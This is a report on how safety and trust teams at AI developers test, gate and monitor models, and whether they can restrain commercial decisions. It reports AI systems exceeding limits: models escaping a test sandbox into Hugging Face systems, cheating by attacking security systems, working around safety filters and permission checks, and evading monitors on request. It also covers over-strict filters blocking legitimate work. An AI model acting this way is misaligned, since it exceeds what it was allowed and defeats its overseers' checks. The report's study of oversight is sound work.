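# Safety and Trust Teams inside AI Companies, and Whether Their Standards Constrain Business Decisions

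## What safety and trust teams do inside an AI company

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each has a safety function, made up of several teams that find out what harm a new model could do, write rules for its release and use, and enforce those rules. The names of these teams change often. The trust and safety team deals with users. It writes the rules for customers, detects violations and acts on the accounts responsible. Anthropic calls this work "safeguards".

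The company that employs a safety team also sells the models, and it usually earns more if it releases them sooner and they refuse less. The team's findings can therefore reduce its employer's income. A safety standard constrains a decision only if the company would have decided otherwise without it. If a company cancels a launch it had already lost interest in, for example, it has followed its safety rules, but the rules did not change its decision.

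Developers divide the work in different ways. Anthropic says its Alignment team studies the risks of models and ways to keep them helpful, honest and harmless. The Frontier Red Team examines what the newest models mean for hacking, biology and autonomous systems, Interpretability researchers study how models work internally, and a Societal Impacts team studies how people use models. Heaton (2025), in *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team*, placed the Frontier Red Team inside both the policy and the research organisations. OpenAI has a head of Preparedness, which covers the most severe risks, and a head of Safety Systems. It also has a Safety Advisory Group, a staff body that reviews the evidence on risk and makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

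### Three kinds of standard

These teams apply three kinds of standard, and each binds a different party.

A frontier safety framework is a published document that binds the developer itself. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what the company will do if a model has them. Its main tool is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with, for instance, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models at that level, Anthropic plans to filter dangerous requests, control who may bypass the filters, reward outsiders who find flaws in them, and protect the model from theft. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not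 to release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Both frameworks concern catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties, defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The frameworks mostly don't cover lesser harms, and Anthropic explicitly leaves other concerns to its usage policy and to research on social effects.

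A usage policy binds customers by listing what they may not do with a model and setting conditions for sensitive uses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) names child safety, election integrity and cybersecurity as areas with prohibitions, and healthcare and finance as industries where customers need more detailed guidance.

The rules for model behaviour apply to the model, as far as training can make it follow them. Anthropic calls its rules a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, last updated in October 2026. These documents describe the conduct that trainers aim for, such as which requests the model should decline and whose instructions come first when two people want different things.

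A request for help growing a dangerous virus falls under the usage policy, the behaviour rules and the framework. The customer has broken the usage policy, the model should decline, and the framework requires the company to have a filter in case the model does not. A request for ten thousand spam messages falls under only the usage policy and the behaviour rules. The difference matters when judging whether these standards constrain the company, because only the framework addresses its own decision to train or release a model. The usage policy limits the business less directly, through the customers it turns away.

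### One model, from training to release

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and replaced it with version 5.2 in November. The history of version 5.1 shows the order in which safety and trust teams usually work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released two days after Mythos 5.1, adds detail on some steps.

**Training.** According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company first trained the model on web text, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, then trained it further to be an assistant that fits the constitution. Researchers on the Alignment team build methods, practice environments and datasets for this second phase. Safeguards staff discuss with the trainers what the model should and should not do, and when they find harmful answers, they can ask for changes to the program that scores answers during training. Anthropic also consulted ThroughLine,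 an online crisis support provider, on how a model should respond to users who talk of harming themselves, so that it neither misreads them nor refuses to talk.

Security staff guard the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief who copies them can run the model without any of the developer's filters. OpenAI lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logs among its protections. Since July 2026, security staff have also had to guard against the models themselves. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills that month escaped their sandbox, a sealed test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI code. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and evaluations wherever a sufficiently capable model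 has access to tools. The responsible teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false.

**Capability tests.** During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model and tests them against the thresholds in its framework. Some tests use a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model is able to do. Anthropic had biology and chemistry experts work through weapons scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. It scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions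 with images, where human experts average 0.221.

Anthropic concluded from all this that it should treat the model as past its first biological threshold, which concerns helping people who have basic training. It placed the model below the second, which concerns replacing the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. No single score is enough to decide whether a model has crossed such a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's system card, complains that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition. Mowshowitz still agrees with the biological finding and thinks most such decisions come out well, but objects to the finding that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating research.

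Sometimes the evidence is clearer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that when the company's testers had Astra attack a hardened web browser, the model found previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working break-in. OpenAI declared Astra its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity.

**Red-teaming.** A red team tests a model by acting as an attacker. Some red teams measure what a model can do with its protections off, as the weapons experts did with the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. Others attack the protections, looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or disguising a request so that a model complies when it should refuse. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers also hire outside attackers and share models with bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute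 and METR, a non-profit evaluator, but Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house.

**Alignment assessment.** An alignment assessment measures what a model tends to do without being told, or against instructions, while capability tests measure what it can do. A common method is the honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

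That is a striking improvement, but a model good at hiding misconduct might produce the same number. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol did, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to.

**Internal deployment.** Long before a model's public release, the developer's staff use it to write code and run experiments. OpenAI now requires each model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff start using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, then suspended access when the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. At Anthropic, monitors of internal use saw Mythos 5.1 work around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they reviewed, apparently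 to finish the task a user had set.

**Safeguards for customers.** The trust and safety team prepares the safeguards that will operate once the model is on sale. The most important is the classifier, an automated filter that labels a prompt, an answer or an account as allowed or suspect. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different classifiers. Fable 5.1, which is available to everyone, blocks much of the biology and cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders, while Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted organisations, permits more of it.

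When a classifier fires, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, stop the answer, warn the customer or close the account. Tests before launch also shape these safeguards. Testers found that a tool that lets Claude operate a computer could help spammers, so before releasing it the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspect accounts.

**Release.** The company's leaders, with advice from safety staff, then decide whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is acceptable. The developer releases the model with a system card, a report on its tests and safeguards. The system card for Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. System cards can change after release. OpenAI (2026) amended the one for Astra twice in late September, once to add results from revised alignment tests and once to cover a new product built on the model.

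Teams monitor users for abuse for as long as the model is on sale. Some abuse, such as a propaganda campaign made of individually harmless posts, is visible only across many conversations, so Anthropic uses software to summarise each conversation and then looks for patterns across the summaries. Investigators also watch hacker forums and publish reports on the worst cases.

### How developers earn money, and what safety work costs

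Developers have four main sources of revenue. Individuals pay for monthly chatbot subscriptions. Programmers pay for developer access, which lets their software send requests to the model, and are charged by the token (a fragment of a word). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) sets the price at $8 per million tokens going in and $40 per million coming out. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts. Developers can also sell advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026 and which brings in more money as the number of users and the time they spend with the product increase.

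The company must weigh this income against its bills for computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Only future sales or new investors can cover those commitments, so even a profitable developer has reason to consider the cost of safety work. Safety work adds to a developer's costs in four ways.

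Delay is the most visible effect of safety work on the business. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer, restarting a major one on 28 August, and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. During a delay like this, a company has no new model to sell, while its rivals may have one.

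Safety filters cost a company money when they block customers who meant no harm. Anthropic accepted a wide margin of error for Fable 5.1, whose classifiers would still block some harmless work, though less than Fable 5's did at launch. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early company figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back from the full model. That is a good rate for casual users, but it is a poor guide for biologists and security engineers, whose work falls exactly where the filters are strictest. Interconnects describes the filters as quite sensitive and potentially frustrating. OpenAI similarly warned that Astra's safety checks may halt long tasks that have nothing to do with hacking.

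Classifiers and monitors are AI models themselves, so running them takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being monitored. That estimate covers only monitored work, so eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) overstates it by likening it to giving up a fifth of an entire computing cluster. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that customers would not pay the cost directly, so it initially comes out of the company's margin. Engineers look for savings, and in a 2024 plan Anthropic proposed having a small, cheap model scan everything and pass only suspicious material to an expensive one.

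Safety work also takes up skilled staff. Anthropic set up a safeguards research team with ten named members, who have the skills to make models more capable instead. The human tests for Mythos 5.1 used several panels of outside specialists. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in AI models, had 16 hours to work on a single problem.

Some of this spending also brings in revenue. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable allow it to offer the model to all users, when otherwise it might have sold it only to vetted ones. Such safeguards are part of the product, and a purely commercial company might well have built them, so they are weak evidence that safety standards constrain business decisions.

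### Origins

Trust and safety work is older than the current AI industry. The name goes back to online marketplaces such as eBay, which around 2000 needed strangers to trust one another enough to trade. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter turned the work into a large profession, with written rules for users, automated detection and human reviewers. By the end of 2018, Facebook had about 30,000 people working on safety and security, roughly half of them content reviewers. The profession also depended heavily on the goodwill of owners. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed about half its workforce within weeks, including trust and safety staff.

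AI developers adopted the methods almost unchanged. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes an early enforcement team that tracked violations, set thresholds for automatic action and sent hard cases to human reviewers. By late 2023, Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* named Trust & Safety as one of six teams leading the company's work on risk, along with Alignment, Assurance, Interpretability, Security and Societal Impacts.

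Safety and trust teams also grew out of the ethics teams at large technology companies. In December 2020, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its Ethical AI team, in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers had asked her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions for complying. She said Google responded by firing her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later, Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving company files outside its systems. Mitchell had been searching for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru.

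The conflict at Microsoft was quieter. In 2020 the company had an ethics and society team of about 30 people, who worked with product designers to put its AI principles into practice. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven, and Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023, as it was rushing OpenAI's models into its products. It kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules, and said it had increased its overall spending on such work. These staff at both companies could advise and publish, but no published rule obliged their employer to wait.

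METR proposed the idea of frontier safety frameworks, and Anthropic adopted the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed, at least on paper, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In October OpenAI told the British government, which was about to host a summit on AI safety, that it was creating two teams, Preparedness and Superalignment, the latter to research how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

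OpenAI's first framework followed in December. The 27-page document proposed a matrix for recording each frontier model's level of risk in several categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). It also created the OpenAI Safety Advisory Group. Twelve companies published frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The documents vary a good deal. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and noted that those of NVIDIA and Cohere focus more on risks in particular fields of use than on catastrophe.

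## Three views on whether these teams can restrain their employer

A frontier developer's own staff and managers judge whether it has complied with its safety framework. People who know the industry well disagree about whether a safety team in that position can restrain its employer. Some think it can. Others think commercial pressure will override the team once enough money is at stake. A third view is that internal teams succeed only when outsiders can inspect and enforce. Some people, including executives at Anthropic and OpenAI, hold more than one of these views.

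### Internal teams can restrain the company

Safety staff know more about a new model than anyone outside the company, because they test it before release and can read the records of its training and internal use. They can also act faster than an outside regulator, which could not meet the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI sets its staff for checking an alarm. Safety staff can sometimes change a decision just by telling managers something the managers did not know.

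In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), argues that safety lets progress go further, and that a technical lead will matter little if people and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it. If he is right, the safety team's work also protects the company's sales. Lehane says OpenAI will slow or stop work on any system it cannot sufficiently safeguard, and that it has done so before.

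Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that competition can reward caution. In his account of this "Race to the Top", the pressure comes mainly through hiring, because a developer that neglects safety loses skilled staff to one that does not. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which Amodei calls only "X". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason, and says those companies then become much more interested in X. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

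Amodei also points to money his company has given up. In October 2026 he answered a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, with a list of costly choices Anthropic had made over the past year. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two lists. Amodei's includes support for California's AI safety law, SB 53, very strict biology filters, the delay of a Mythos model, a clash with the US Department of War and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's includes $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped commitments to slow or stop unilaterally. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the new policy as necessary flexibility, but agreed that Anthropic could have handled three other matters better. Mowshowitz accepts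 that Amodei's choices cost the company a great deal, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

Even if Amodei describes every item on his list accurately, these were decisions by the company's leaders. They are evidence that some leaders will make sacrifices for safety, but we can't tell from them whether a safety team could have restrained leaders who were unwilling to. Several are also political positions that no release standard required.

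The argument is therefore most convincing where leaders already agree with their safety staff. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), a researcher at a frontier developer said that leaders there raised the dangers of self-improving AI unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. Such support seems to matter a good deal. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which draws on 25 interviews and a survey of more than 300 people in product management, found that committed leaders and clear company principles made some responsible practices up to fourteen times more likely.

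### Commercial pressure wins

Commercial pressure can override a safety team even when nobody has bad intentions. Managers set the team's budget, decide its members' pay and promotion, and choose the launch date. The team can usually only advise. At OpenAI, as Stelling and colleagues record, the company's leaders can approve or reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. People soon stop listening to staff who object to every launch, so staff learn to save their objections for the worst cases. Each launch that goes well also makes the next objection harder to argue.

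Rivals add to the pressure. In *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019), a technology executive says that a company puts itself at a disadvantage by following rules nobody else has to follow. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that "holding a model back is expensive" because developers need to raise another $20 billion or so every year and must show investors growing revenue. Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real".

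Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's Superalignment team and left in 2024, is the best-known holder of this view. He said the company's safety culture and processes had not kept pace with its product teams. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls this the most direct public statement about these tensions. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he quit in 2026. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio has urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers altogether.

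Commercial pressure rarely abolishes safety work. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), which compares OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, presents OpenAI as a clear case of tension between safety governance and rapid deployment, but does not claim that the company has rejected safety governance outright. The committees and principles remain, but there is less time to use them. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers of frontier models complained that they now get far less time with a model before release.

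A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai safety has 12 months left*, argues that the restraints on AI companies are weakening. In its account, developers have so far had to please the scarce researchers who build their models, but will answer to shareholders instead as AI takes over more of that work and the companies sell shares to the public. This is a forecast, and twelve months seems too exact. But it identifies a weakness in the Race to the Top, which depends on researchers being hard to replace.

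### The incentive in numbers

An invented example shows how sensible managers might overrule a safety team that is right. None of these figures describes a real company.

Suppose the team asks for a four-week delay that would cost the company $400 million in lost profit. The extra work would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost the company $10 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The company's expected gain from waiting is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, which is less than the $400 million it would lose, so it ships. Society as a whole, including the company, would gain 1% of $60 billion, or $600 million, so waiting would be better for society.

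In general, the company waits only if the reduction in risk, multiplied by its own loss in a disaster, exceeds the cost of delay. With these figures, the reduction would have to be more than four percentage points, whereas waiting benefits society if the reduction is more than about two-thirds of a point. If the true reduction lies between the two, a safety team could measure the risk perfectly and convince every manager that it is right, but the company would still not wait unless something changed what it stands to lose.

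| Invented change | Company gains by waiting | Waiting costs it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $400 million | Ships |
| Courts make it pay 80% of other people's losses | $500 million | $400 million | Waits |
| Its reputation for caution wins contracts worth $350 million in profit | $450 million | $400 million | Waits |
| A rule makes rivals wait too, so it loses no customers to them | $100 million | $50 million | Waits |

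Liability stops the company from shipping once it expects to pay more than 60% of other people's losses. Even if the law made it pay for everything, the company would still ship if victims won only half their cases, because its expected share would be 50%. The company must also be able to pay, since one that would go bankrupt after the first $15 billion has little reason to worry about the next $15 billion.

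Reputation works only if customers can see that the company waited, and why. They will not pay extra for a careful delay if they cannot tell it from slow engineering.

The shared rule helps because, in this example, $350 million of the $400 million is business that rivals would have taken. It would help much less if the company were only losing a month's sales. Somebody also has to check that developers follow the rule, since each has a reason to cheat: the one that ships early can take customers from all those that wait.

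A company might also wait out of conscience. If its leaders cared about other people's losses at least 60% as much as their own, they would wait without a law or rule requiring it, and this is roughly what Amodei claims for Anthropic. But the example makes the safety team's job too easy by assuming that everyone accepts the figure of one percentage point. Real estimates are guesses, and a manager who wants to ship can usually find a lower one.

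### Internal teams need outsiders who can inspect and enforce

When safety staff have the knowledge but lack the power to restrain their employer, many researchers who have studied such teams recommend connecting them to someone who has that power. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) proposed that companies let staff at several levels veto a project, and that people inside and outside the company coordinate their pressure. A safety lead who can say that an auditor will ask about a test, or that the law requires it, does not need to persuade the head of product on moral grounds.

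The developers now ask for this themselves. Lehane writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and wants Congress to replace that system with mandatory requirements and independent verification. Amodei proposes laws on risk assessment, testing, auditing and the pace of development. He would also place outside evaluators, called embedded assessors, inside each developer, with access like that of employees. People who believe in their own safety teams can still have good reason to want outsiders to supervise them. In the invented example, the company would rather wait than ship if its rivals had to wait too.

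A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that suits it, so it matters a lot who writes the rules. One of Calvin's complaints was about a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. He thought it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

Rules can also produce paperwork instead of protection. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) cites research on privacy laws, which created whole departments of specialists and extensive documentation but gave consumers weak protection. Some AI researchers expect similar problems with red lines, or fixed limits on AI. One told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it was meant to capture. Another said verification would be "a nightmare". Participants in that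 study were split on red lines, but almost all favoured transparency.

Inspection at release might come too late. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 17 expected developers or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. An outside check would have to cover internal deployment to include those models.

### What ethics staff say about their influence

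Much of the research on these questions comes from interviews with people who worked on ethics or "responsible AI" at technology companies. Metcalf and colleagues spoke to 17, all from companies with more than 1,000 employees and a large presence in California. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who had no ethics role. Ahlawat and colleagues spoke to 26 people at eight companies in 2023.

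Most of these people described a job with little authority. At the companies Ali and colleagues studied, product managers held the power and controlled time and resources. One former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would stand up for the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch. A scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues about being brought in three months before a major product shipped and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. In general, staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it. Several thought this was right, and that product managers should be the ones to weigh the findings against cost and usefulness.

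Working conditions made it harder for these teams to restrain their employers. In Rakova and colleagues' study, 14 of the 26 people worked on their projects alone and 11 did the work in their own time. Organisations mostly acted only when the press or regulators pushed them. An intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, and he never saw evidence that strong.

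Still, the teams did change some products. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had more success when a product team consulted them early, before changing direction would threaten the launch date. One avoided words like "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. Some companies in Ahlawat and colleagues' study required ethics reviews before release. Senior leaders there read the documents closely, and reviewers could require essential changes before launch. The arguments that worked were about regulation, product quality or an impending crisis, and other ethical concerns rarely became priorities. One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics never makes you money but "can save you a lot of money".

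The most recent evidence shows that the work has become more professional but not much more powerful. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025 and found more dedicated jobs, more compulsory checks and wider use of testing tools. But more than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and staff frequently met resistance from leaders when it would cost money or delay a launch. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

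These studies share a weakness in that they mostly record what staff say. Only two of the 161 involved controlled experiments, and none of the four interview studies compared similar launches with and without an ethics team. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated. Successes are also easy to miss because, as Metcalf and colleagues note, companies rarely talk about products they decided not to launch.

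It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier developers. Many of the staff interviewed worked on fairness or on explaining a model's decisions, across many products. One told Ahlawat and colleagues that the ethics team had no product of its own and had to find some to work on. A frontier safety team should have more influence, because it has a few very important models to test and a published framework sets out when its evidence matters. The disasters it worries about would also hurt the company directly, whereas an unfair algorithm mostly harms its users.

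But a frontier developer loses far more money from a delay, and its managers have the same powers over budgets and careers. They can also close a team, as Microsoft did with its ethics and society team. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at frontier developers, about the automation of AI research. Only three of the 25 raised a conflict between commercial incentives and safety, but this is weak evidence about safety teams because the interviews were about a different topic.

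I think the interviews show that staff who can only advise seldom stop a launch. This evidence is much weaker for a team whose approval the company has publicly promised to obtain.

### Where the views part

The sharpest disagreement is over whether safety teams have the authority to stop a release. If these teams can restrain the company, they should have prevented some launches that leaders wanted. Someone who thinks commercial pressure wins would expect leaders to overrule the staff, or the staff to give way first. A related question is whether standards stay fixed when they become expensive. Calvin sees a revision of Anthropic's policy as a broken commitment, while Amodei sees it as a sensible correction.

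Enforcing rules against users is a milder test of a safety team's power than delaying a model, because banning one customer usually costs the company much less. If commercial pressure decides these cases too, the company is likely to be strict with small accounts and lenient with large ones. A safety team's independence depends partly on who sets its budget and whether anyone, such as internal audit, can bypass managers and report to the board.

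Departures are harder to interpret. A resignation may mean that the safety staff lost an important argument, or that one person wanted a stricter standard than colleagues thought reasonable. It may even be part of how the Race to the Top works, since Leike took his expertise from OpenAI to Anthropic. People who trust outside checks need to show that scrutiny from an assessor or regulator changed a company's decision and didn't just lead it to write a longer report.

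## Who can stop a release

At a frontier developer, the people who test a model for danger are rarely the people who decide whether to release it. The company's framework describes the relationship between the two groups. Some safety bodies can only advise the decision-maker, who may reject their advice. A body with a veto can block a release by withholding consent. A framework can also contain a duty to stop, which forbids the decision-maker to release the model under certain conditions.

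Whether a duty to stop a release is stronger than a veto depends on who decides if its conditions are met. If the chief executive decides, they can judge a model safe enough and release it without breaking the rule.

### OpenAI

OpenAI describes its procedure in the *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026. OpenAI (2026) calls the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That document defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is a much higher bar than the newer framework sets.

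OpenAI's procedure starts with automated tests. For each test, staff choose in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level of ability. They treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to draw it out. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI describes as safety leaders from different parts of the company.

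The group then finds that the model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. Under both documents, the finding reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how good the tests were. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it could not rule that out.

For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains with them in place. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already create. Under the OpenAI framework, the group should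 make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This puts some pressure on the group to find a way for the launch to proceed.

All of this produces only a recommendation. Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, to the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person can decide without waiting for the Safety Advisory Group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its advice. The board can reverse the decision, and OpenAI (2025) says the board's Safety and Security Committee, set up in May 2024, oversees major releases. The board could also reverse decisions under the first version of the framework, in 2023. Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the group was then to send its reports to the leaders and the board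 at the same time.

The leaders cannot ignore the risk altogether. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, if residual risks "exceed acceptable risk levels, the model is not deployed" until further safeguards reduce them enough. OpenAI must also write down why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. But this rule sets no figure for an acceptable chance of disaster, so a chief executive can overrule the Safety Advisory Group without breaking it, simply by disagreeing with the group about what is acceptable.

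ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made a similar complaint about the 2025 text. The critic found it better organised than its predecessor, but objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance for them to meet, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

Such wording now has some legal importance because California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that what counts as a violation is unclear. The law may also give companies a reason to stay vague, since a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. Even the maximum fine is far less than the cost of delaying a major model.

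The *Preparedness Framework* is stricter at the Critical level, where it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt can end.

OpenAI came close to triggering this rule in August 2026, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter controls and a pause on any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. OpenAI did not halt all development or explain how these steps fitted the halt rule. It may have counted the new controls as the specified safeguards. Or it may have seen a difference between finding a Critical ability and being unable to rule one out, although its governance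 framework describes treating the two alike as a cautious practice.

### Anthropic

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), make the decision. Under the policy, in-house experts assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the company's released models and some internal ones. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models.

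The officer's responsibilities include approving relevant decisions about individual models, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure the work has enough resources, and deciding how to interpret unclear passages. Since the officer and the chief executive both have to approve a Risk Report, the officer seems to have a veto. But the policy does not explain what happens if the two disagree, and an officer who owes the job to the chief executive may hesitate to oppose them.

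The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, normally receive the decision after the two have made it. Each has a veto only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the danger because rivals' models create much of it anyway. Both must then approve the Risk Report in advance. The policy does not name anyone to decide when the argument is important enough to require their approval. That question could fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy and is one of the two people whose authority the answer would limit.

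Many more people can object to a release than can stop one. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the complete Risk Report, and most other staff get a version with few cuts. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they prefer, to the officer or to an executive who does not work under the officer. At least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer. The board gets a summary of these reports every quarter. However, the policy does not require Anthropic to hold back a model while it investigates a report.

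Outside reviewers can also comment but cannot block a release. The policy requires an external review only when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust can ask for one at other times. Reviewers receive the report at about the same time as the board and the trust, and they have 30 days to comment, so the two executives will usually have decided already.

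In May, METR (2026) published its review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. This access was unusually good, but the review came out more than two months after the report, so it could influence only later decisions.

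Anthropic's duties to delay are narrower than OpenAI's. They apply only to models that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and they depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good protections, it must delay until its own are at least as good. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether either situation applies. In other cases, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the choice with the company.

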